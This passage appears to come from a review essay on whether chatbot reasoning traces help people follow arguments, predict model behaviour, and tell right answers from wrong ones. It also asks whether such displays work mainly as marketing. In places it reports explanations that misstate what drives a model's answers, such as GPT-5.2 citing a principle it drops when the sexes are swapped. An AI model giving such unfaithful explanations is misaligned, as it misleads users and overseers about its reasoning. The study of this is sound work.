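|---|---|---|
| Following the argument | Seeing why a late flu season makes a January jab worthwhile | Readers summarise the argument or answer questions about it |
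| Predicting the model | Expecting the chatbot to say no if the user asks about June instead | Readers guess the model's answer to a changed question, and researchers compare the guess with the real answer |
| Feeling that one has understood | Closing the box satisfied | Readers rate their understanding or confidence |

Researchers can mark a summary or a prediction as wrong. A rating shows only how much readers think they understood.

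### Following the argument

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate text that accompanied answers to questions about a person's life, such as which facts held true at the same time. One group of 25 read DeepSeek-R1's raw traces. A second group read summaries of those traces and a third read post-hoc explanations, both written by GPT-4o-mini. The last group read short, correct derivations that a program had assembled from the facts. Each person saw five examples.

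| Rating from 1 to 5 | Raw trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Program's derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Found the task mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Felt frustrated | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers call these figures medians, though values like 3.46 look more like means. The differences in effort and frustration between raw traces and summaries were statistically significant, but the difference in mental demand was not.

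Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text. Raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's derivations, which readers found easiest to follow, were among the least useful for training. This fits the suggestion that the text that helps a model most may explain things poorly to people. But the researchers only had participants rate the texts and did not test whether they understood them.

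*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 people. The software uses a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. It then shows the phases either as expandable blocks or along a timeline, with a short summary of each and the raw text a few clicks away. Each participant used both layouts and plain raw text, with a different problem for each.

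Two researchers scored each participant's summary of the model's strategy from 0 to 2, without knowing which display the participant had used. The median was 1.5 for both the block and timeline layouts and 1 for raw text. Thirteen people using the blocks found the step at which the model became confident in its answer, compared with 11 using raw text and 8 using the timeline. Participants estimated the share of the trace spent on checking far more accurately with the layouts, but this is mostly because the layouts displayed that share. They found the work easier with the layouts but did not finish faster.

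The layouts did help people notice how much of a trace can be checking. In one problem, checking and refining made up 88% of the lines, and one participant remarked that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. A structured overview therefore seems to help readers grasp the outline of a long trace. It cannot show them whether the model needed the checking, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that the trace matches the model's computation.

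A reader can follow every sentence of a trace without knowing which sentences affected the later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) describes a test of this on simple maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on.

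Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a scientific background. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only 40% of the time.

One example shows why the task is hard. A problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the trace later contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, but deleting it changes nothing, because the model can still find the distance in the question. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting that sentence makes the model continue differently. The participants probably understood the arithmetic, so the result doesn't count against using a trace to check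 an answer. It does weaken the strong claim, because people could not see how the model had used its own text.

### Predicting what the model will do

If an explanation gives the real grounds for a decision, it should help someone predict the next one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this as a test. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and a similar patient who differs in, say, age, and predicts what the first model will decide. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

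score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 family. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations.

The researchers also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped the predictors anticipate its behaviour better, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence so far for the strong claim.

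Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

The positive result may not extend to ordinary conversations. Most of the questions in this experiment described a patient, employee or customer through a short list of features, so an explanation could name the features that mattered. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used open-ended prompts on which models had behaved oddly or made mistakes. Explanations by two Qwen models did not help any of the five predictor models, which included Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger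 ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

All of these predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. Each person saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and guessed how the model would answer a related one, then guessed again after reading GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning or an explanation it wrote after answering. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct guesses in 700.

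Explanations helped people most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, and misled them when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Language models in the same study gained much more, 15 to 31 percentage points on average. The comparison isn't exact, since the models saw more questions and could decline to guess, but it suggests that explanations can contain useful information that people don't pick up.

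### The feeling of having understood

Hong and Roth's participants also rated their confidence in each guess. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, far more than a two-point gain in accuracy would justify. Some of the rise may come from seeing each question a second time.

Readers can also overrate how well they understand a model, because a clear argument for an answer can look like an account of how the model reached it. Bhambri and colleagues asked readers whether the text had helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The program's derivations scored 4.86, higher than any text based on the model's trace, although they contained no information about how the model worked.

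In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people use a chatbot to solve ten logic problems like those on a law school entrance exam, then compared their scores with how well they thought they had done. People who saw a summary of the chatbot's reasoning enjoyed using it more than those who saw only its answers, but scored no better. All the groups overestimated their performance. In the researchers' analysis, enjoyment rather than trust explained the link between seeing the reasoning and overestimation, perhaps because people take text that is easy to read as a sign that they have mastered the problem.

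A third group saw full traces, scored lower, and overestimated themselves most. That result is harder to interpret because the group's traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5, and its members had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which both models did equally well, but the models' writing may not have been equally clear.

### What people can do with a trace

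The best argument for displaying traces is that one can be useful if a reader spots something in it and can act on it, even if it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

A trace can show readers that the model misread their question. *Reasoning*, teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco, points out that an answer may follow one interpretation of an ambiguous question while the reasoning shows that the model considered several. For example, someone who asks what a football coach earns gets a figure whichever sport the model assumes. If the trace mentions the American college league, a British reader can see the misunderstanding and ask again.

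A trace can also help someone find where an answer went wrong. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions. Their 50 participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts. But they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step text, and the formats they preferred led them to flag more correct solutions as wrong. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so the finding favours short, plain working and doesn't conflict with the evidence from Felder and colleagues that people need some structure to follow a long trace.

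Users need even less understanding to stop a run early. If a chatbot spends twenty minutes on a report about the wrong company, one early line of the trace is enough for the user to notice. A summary would also work if it names the company and appears while the model is still working.

Developers have the strongest case for seeing traces, because they can test what a trace suggests. Suppose a company's support chatbot keeps refusing refunds, and its traces repeatedly mention a 14-day limit. The developer finds an old policy in the prompt, removes it and runs the same 50 questions again. If the refusals stop, the trace was a good clue. If they continue, the developer has lost a few minutes but won't wrongly blame the old policy. A trace can therefore be useful even if it is sometimes unfaithful, as long as it suggests likely causes often enough to be worth reading. A vague or inaccurate summary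 suggests fewer likely causes, so the complaints on Google's forum were reasonable.

People may also learn a method from a chatbot's reasoning, though the evidence concerns explanations and AI tools generally rather than traces. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic work, describes a study in which people who read AI explanations of maths problems did better on later test questions than people who saw only the correct answers. They gained most if they tried the problems first. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised experiment, undergraduates with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test, and the gain lasted at least a week. A trace may also contain mistakes that a learner doesn't recognise. Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude's visible thinking could include "incorrect, misleading, or half-baked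 thoughts".

### Editing the reasoning

Some researchers want users to change the trace as well as read it. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a prototype called Hippo, in which a second model breaks DeepSeek-R1's trace into a tree of topics. Users can add to the tree and rewrite or delete any part of it. When the model seems to be guessing about the user, for instance about their budget, Hippo pauses and asks. It then replaces the original trace with the edited text, and R1 writes its answer from that. This should work in principle, since the experiments that inserted hints into traces showed that inserted text shapes answers.

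Sixteen people used both Hippo and a plain trace, which they could also edit, to think through dilemmas such as whether to take over a parent's finances. On a seven-point scale, their sense of control averaged 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain trace, and their awareness of the model's assumptions averaged 6.25 and 4.69. Their ratings of the answer, the insights they gained and their own caution did not differ significantly between the two.

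Everyone answered Hippo's questions, but people rarely edited anything unprompted, and only four typed their own views into the plain trace. One said they knew they could edit it but not where to start. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the questions, and a chatbot could ask about someone's budget before answering without showing any reasoning. Pang and colleagues did not test whether the edits produced better answers. They acknowledge that the links Hippo draws between the reasoning and the answer reflect similar meaning and don't show that one caused the other. Once a user rewrites a trace, it becomes a detailed instruction and is no longer a record of the model's work.

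### Algebra, medical advice and web research

How much displayed reasoning helps depends on what the reader can check. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, and it writes 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, then x − 6 = 5, then x = 11. The pupil can check every line, and can also put 11 into the original equation, where both sides equal 27. If the chatbot had written 3x − 2 on the first line, it would have arrived at 7, which gives 15 on one side and 19 on the other. The pupil would see from this that the answer is wrong, and could find the mistake by checking the steps.

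The pupil needs a short worked solution, ideally after trying the problem alone. A raw trace is a worse choice even when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained only on valid solutions to school maths problems gave invalid working for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. A pupil who checked only the final answer could copy a method that doesn't work.

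Medical advice can be harder for readers to check. Suppose someone who takes an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The trace reads, "ACE inhibitor. Ibuprofen can blunt effect, kidney risk. Short course, healthy adult, probably fine." The reader could look up each term and still not know whether the model had weighed the risks properly or left one out. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical terms may make an explanation convincing to a layperson when a doctor would see a flaw in it. They propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A model might set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

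That proposal suits the doctor better than the patient, who cannot evaluate the evidence but does know their own circumstances. Someone with kidney disease can see that the assumption "healthy adult" is wrong for them. The most useful display for a layperson would list what the answer assumes about them and which facts would change it, and tell them to check with a pharmacist. The patient could ask again with one of those facts changed, to see whether the advice changes as listed. A second model could write the list, but either model might omit an assumption that mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so explanations presented as arguments still need to be faithful.

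The log of actions is the most useful part of a web research trace. Suppose someone asks whether it is cheaper to rent in Newport or Swansea, meaning the Welsh cities, and the log shows a search for "average rent Newport Rhode Island". The user can stop the run immediately. If the search is right, the user can open the source page and check the figure and its date. If the answer gives a rent for Swansea but no page in the log contains one, the figure did not come from the research.

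The user still can't check the reasons the model writes between entries, or tell from the log whether the model understood a page. The best display would therefore also link each figure in the answer to the passage it came from. Long research runs may open dozens of pages, so the phases and expandable blocks that helped people with long traces could help here too. Software could group the entries by website or search without using another model to rewrite them.

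## Whether a trace helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

The fifth premise is that reading a trace helps people judge whether the answer is right. The pupil who checks the working for 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 can catch a mistake, but few readers check every line, and a page of working may make them more likely to agree. Researchers test this by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept.

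### Why a rise in trust settles nothing

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system. When the system gave reasons but no sources, participants rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Without reasons or sources, the ratings were 2.58 for right answers and 2.81 for wrong ones. A survey would have found that reasons made people far more satisfied, but their satisfaction did not indicate which answers were right.

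An explanation can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 students on visual puzzles in which they picked the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

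Overall accuracy can barely change even when a trace leads judges to accept more wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test in which 14 AI models judged whether answers to questions about images were right. When the answers came with a chain of thought, the share of wrong answers the models rejected fell by 13.8 percentage points on average, but their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. A judge who becomes less strict accepts more right answers along with the wrong ones, so the two changes can largely cancel out in overall accuracy. These judges were models, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

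A study therefore has to count right and wrong answers separately. One useful way to combine the two counts is false trust, the share of the answers a user accepts as correct that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Suppose a user sees 100 answers, half of them wrong, and accepts 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. False trust is 30/70, or 43%. If the same user switches to an AI that gets 90 of 100 right, and still accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, they accept 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so false trust drops to 6/78, or 8%. The user is no better at spotting mistakes, but there are fewer to miss. False trust is therefore comparable only between groups who saw equally accurate answers. It can also be low because a user rejects almost everything and so accepts few wrong answers.

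### Exam questions that readers could not solve

The most direct test of traces is Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). High school graduates each judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems were right. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of them wrongly. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems themselves. They earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

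There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right (one-sided), or arguments for and against it (two-sided). DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided and two-sided texts after seeing only the question and the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | False trust |
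|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, people who saw traces accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answers, but no more wrong ones. Given 50 right and 50 wrong answers, people who saw only the answers would accept about 30 right ones and 27 wrong ones, while people who saw traces would accept 37 or 38 right ones and 27 wrong ones. This doesn't fit well with the abstract's conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". If traces had that effect, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen about as much as acceptance of right ones.

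The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the group with no explanation had the highest false trust of the five. Palod and colleagues attribute this in a footnote to people with limited knowledge being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when they see only an answer. That is plausible, but it implies that the added text helped them tell the difference. The abstract's description fits one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though much less for wrong ones.

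We also can't conclude that traces work, because each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements. The 95% confidence interval for wrong answers accepted runs from 44% to 63% with the trace and from 44% to 64% without any explanation. If we treat every judgement as independent, the trace could have raised or lowered acceptance of wrong answers by up to 14 points, and raised acceptance of right answers by 2 to 28 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because one person's four judgements of wrong answers are not independent. Palod and colleagues also ran regressions that allowed for differences between people, but these compared every group with the two-sided one, so they didn't test traces directly against the answer alone.

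Summaries, the format closest to what ChatGPT and Claude show, did slightly better than the answer alone on both counts, but worse than the full trace at getting people to accept right answers. An integral problem in the paper suggests why. The full trace works through it line by line, so someone who remembers calculus can follow each step. The summary replaces the longest part of the working with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and the result, so readers can't check that part.

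Palod and colleagues favour two-sided explanations. People who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, so they weren't simply more suspicious. But the evidence is thin here too. The paper calls this the only format that improved acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, but by its own figures the summary also improved both. In the regressions, two of twelve comparisons of people's verdicts were statistically significant. People with two-sided explanations gave more correct verdicts than people with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). A study that makes twelve comparisons will often produce one or two such results by chance, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

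The arguments against an answer can also be weak. For the integral, which R1 had solved correctly, they are slips someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity. Such a list would fit almost any answer, so it may make a reader check again, but it gives them no particular reason to doubt this one.

Participants also said, before seeing each answer, whether they could solve the problem. This table gives the share of correct verdicts in each case.

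| What people saw | "I know the answer immediately" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation, probably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own, and a long text could persuade them to abandon a correct answer. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with two-sided explanations. Among people who could not solve it at all, traces produced both the most correct verdicts and the lowest false trust, at 43.9%. Each percentage is based on only part of a group's 200 or so judgements, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

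After giving a verdict, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, which were written by a model that had never seen how R1 solved the problem, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. People judged answers less accurately when they called the trace helpful (55.8% of verdicts were right) than when they called it unhelpful (66.7%). They had also accepted more of the answers, 86.7% compared with 35.6%. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

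### When the reader knows something the AI does not

Chatbot users often know relevant things they haven't typed in, such as how a job candidate came across in an interview. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), Chen, Gao and Liang tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge. They asked 752 people to play hiring managers. For each candidate, participants predicted the outcome, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct prediction.

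A formula determined the true outcomes from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, with fit counting most. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI still did not.

One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking". A second saw a brief version of Gemini's reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three arguments for the same recommendation.

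In the first half, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. The AI was the better predictor in this half because it made better use of the same information, and the researchers report that the extra agreement modestly improved accuracy. In the second half, people had more useful information than the AI and should have overruled it more often. They did, but less so when they saw its reasoning, with agreement at 77.3% without reasoning and about 81.5% with it. Brief reasoning had nearly the same effect as extensive reasoning, so a shorter display would not have solved the problem.

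Chen and colleagues measured how much people gained from knowing about personality fit by subtracting their accuracy in the first half from their accuracy in the second. The gain was 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. They conclude that visible reasoning crowds out what people know.

Part of that gap may have another cause. The gain is the difference between two scores, so it also shrinks if the first score goes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy rose from 60% to 78% without reasoning and from 62% to 77% with it. The gain would fall from 18 points to 15, but two of the three missing points would come from the higher first score. Something like this probably happened to some degree, given the modest benefit in the first half. The agreement rates are stronger evidence, because people followed the AI about four points more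 often when they had been told that it lacked the most important fact.

The reasoning was based on education and experience, and may have been sound on those points. But reading it carefully could not show anyone how much the missing rating should count. This is over-reliance, which means following an AI's advice when one's own knowledge would have done better, and a fully faithful trace would not have prevented it.

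### Flaws that readers overlook

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice bad reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its chain of thought. Some chains were sound. In others, the researchers removed an important step, or added a contradiction or a detail that was not in the scenario. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

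| Chain of thought | Said it contained an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two thirds of the contradictions and inventions, so many of them were reading with some care, but they missed about 60% of the omissions. An omission leaves nothing on the page to notice, so a reader has to think of what should have been there. Omissions were the most common kind of error in explanations that six AI models wrote for similar scenarios. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have considered a removed step too obvious to need stating.

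Participants' trust averaged 1.99 when they noticed an error and 3.12 when they missed one, which was close to the average for sound chains. Participants who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system and to report no error. The study can't establish which came first, since noticing an error could lower agreement, and agreement could make people less likely to look for errors.

Confident wording also made participants somewhat less likely to report errors. The researchers rewrote chains with confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" or hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps". With confident wording, 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages seem to include chains with sound reasoning, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

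Moral questions are a demanding test because people disagree about the right verdict and have strong intuitions. But the experiment was easier than ordinary use in one way, because participants were asked directly whether there was an error, and chatbot users aren't.

### Reasons compared with sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta's answers came with reasons, links to sources, both or neither. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so without any help the wrong answers seemed more believable than the right ones. The false trust figures below are calculated from the two acceptance rates.

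| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 54% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49% |

Reasons made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. False trust still fell a little, because acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. False trust should therefore not be the only measure, since it can fall even when people act on more wrong answers. Only sources without reasons clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding reasons to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

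These reasons were ordinary justifications. Kim and colleagues got reasons for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, much as Palod and colleagues did for one-sided explanations. Three of the twelve justifications for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory reasons and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Different questions had contradictory and consistent reasons, so the questions could explain some of the difference, but 19 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because Theta contradicted itself.

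A reader can catch such a mistake with just the text and some division. Most of Theta's justifications didn't contradict themselves, so a reader who doubted one had to look up the facts, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, participants who opened one got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they still answered wrong nearly two thirds of the time.

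People check more when checking is easy. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants had the evidence passages next to the AI's answer. About 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in this experiment, and participants often used the evidence to recognize persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less turned to the evidence.

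### Why the studies disagree

Cohen and colleagues found the clearest benefit from explanations. They gave 80 students ten logic questions like those in the entrance exam for American law schools, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. Students who saw its explanations accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only the answer. They also replaced 47.5% of its wrong answers with the right one, compared with 27.5%. Their overall score was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the answer-only group and 60% for ChatGPT-5 alone. Students in the other groups, who saw explanations by human experts or the model's estimated probability for each option, did not outperform the AI.

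The same researchers found no such benefit with the visual puzzles. In a second experiment, 100 students in five groups attempted these puzzles. Any kind of help from the AI roughly doubled students' scores compared with working alone, but students who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer. Students who saw written explanations fixed only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

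Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to how well the explanation fits the task. A logic question is a short passage of text, so the reader can check a claim about what it implies by rereading it. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes and compare them with the picture. The two experiments also used different models, whose explanations may have differed in quality, so the task format may not account for the whole difference.

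Their result for logic questions should be treated with caution. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper gives the same test statistic for two different outcomes, which suggests a copying error. In the much larger study by Fernandes and colleagues, which used the same kind of problem, summaries of the chatbot's reasoning did not raise scores. The results may differ because summaries leave out steps readers need to check the logic, but such a large effect in such a small group may well shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

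Still, most of the results are consistent once we consider what readers could check. Explanations helped most with logic questions, which contain everything needed to check an answer. People with school knowledge could partly check the answers to Palod and colleagues' science problems, and the trace may have helped them recognise right answers but not detect wrong ones. Most justifications for Kim and colleagues' obscure facts gave readers little to check, and people accepted more answers, both right and wrong. In the hiring task, the text could be sound but leave out the decisive fact.

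The readers who can benefit from a trace are those able to check steps they could not have produced. Someone who could not have written a legal argument, for example, may be able to check that a quoted clause is in the contract. A reader who can solve the problem hardly needs the trace, as with the participants who recognised the exam answers, and may be distracted by it. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can't use it. Expertise is different from having relevant information, which the participants in Chen and colleagues' study had but did not fully use. Chen and colleagues note that professionals could be harder to sway because they trust their own knowledge, or easier to sway if the AI uses the jargon of their field.

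These experiments also provide limited evidence about everyday use. The AI was wrong in 40% to 50% of cases in the studies by Palod, Cohen and Kim and their colleagues, because a study with very few mistakes could not measure how people handle them. Errors on school-level questions are much rarer in ordinary use. Someone who has read 50 good traces may stop reading them, so a trace would not help with the next answer. No experiment here followed people for long enough to find out whether this happens. Only Palod and colleagues showed people unedited traces, which are what the companies' original claim was about. Chen and colleagues used shortened versions of Gemini's reasoning, and the others used explanations written for readers.

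### Designs that did better

The designs that improved people's judgement gave them something to check or a reason to doubt. Arguments for and against the answer helped in Palod and colleagues' study, subject to the reservations about its size. Evidence helped when people could reach it easily.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested short, truthful notes about where an answer came from. They had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of responses to the same question, one based on good sources and the other on few or none. Without notes, participants chose the better response as the one they trusted more in 84 of 300 comparisons. The researchers then added notes that listed the passages supporting the better response and said, for example, that the other response had "no traceable origin". With the notes, participants chose the better response in 165 cases.

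This result was partly inevitable because the notes practically labelled the weaker response. Six people also made at least half of the 300 comparisons, so the choices reflect the habits of very few readers. But the experiment shows that people will act on honest information about an answer's weaknesses, at least on factual questions. Some participants wrote that they did not care about sources when a question was subjective. To write notes about an answer's weaknesses, a chatbot would need a way to identify which of its answers lacked support. For web research, software can often do this by checking whether an answer rests on any page the system opened, whereas a model's own statement that it is sure may be wrong.

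Estimated probabilities could serve a similar purpose, but their usefulness depends on how well they match the model's actual accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, students who saw the model's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, the most of any group, though again the difference may have been due to chance. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, slightly worse than students who saw only the answer.

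Short, plain working also made planted errors easier to find in a study by Lim and colleagues. Participants who read plain step-by-step text located the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound solutions. For the most popular format (preferred by 26% of participants), a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. All the solutions reached the right final answer before the researchers altered them, so the study measured how well people find a bad step, not whether they would then reject the answer.

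Some obvious remedies did not work. Chen and colleagues had people commit to their own decision before seeing the AI's, a common way to prevent anchoring, but visible reasoning still raised agreement with the AI. Warning people that the AI lacked a key fact didn't remove the effect either. Having another AI look for flaws has the same weakness as having a person do it. In Park and colleagues' tests, six models found 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. A prompt specifically about missing steps raised detection of omissions to 90%, but the model then also reported a missing step in half of the reasoning chains that had none.

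## Whether the display works as marketing

People may like a product more for showing its reasoning even if the text doesn't improve their judgement. By the test set out earlier, a display is merely marketing if uninformative text would earn the company as much trust and business. Researchers have so far run only parts of that test. One team compared invented "thinking" with none, and others varied how a service delivered the same results. The oldest evidence predates chatbots and comes from websites that make people wait.

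### The labour illusion

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, asked 266 people to search for a flight on an imitation travel site. Everyone received the same flights at the same prices. Some people got them immediately. The rest waited 10 to 60 seconds and watched either a progress bar alone or a bar with a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching and the fares it had "found". Participants then rated the service's value on a seven-point scale that combined its quality, whether they would use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve. The average rating was 5.36 with the list and 4.96 with the bar alone. Ratings were higher with the list at every waiting time, but they tended to fall as the wait grew.

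In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites that returned identical results, one instantly and one after a delay. When the slower site showed its list of searches, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the shares were 42% and 23%. *The Labor Illusion* uses its title as the name for this effect, in which people value a service more when they can watch it work for them, even if the result is the same.

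Buell and Norton think that people who see effort feel grateful, and that this gratitude makes the service seem more valuable. Participants' ratings of effort, gratitude and value fit this explanation, but the ratings are all from the same survey, so they cannot show which of the three came first.

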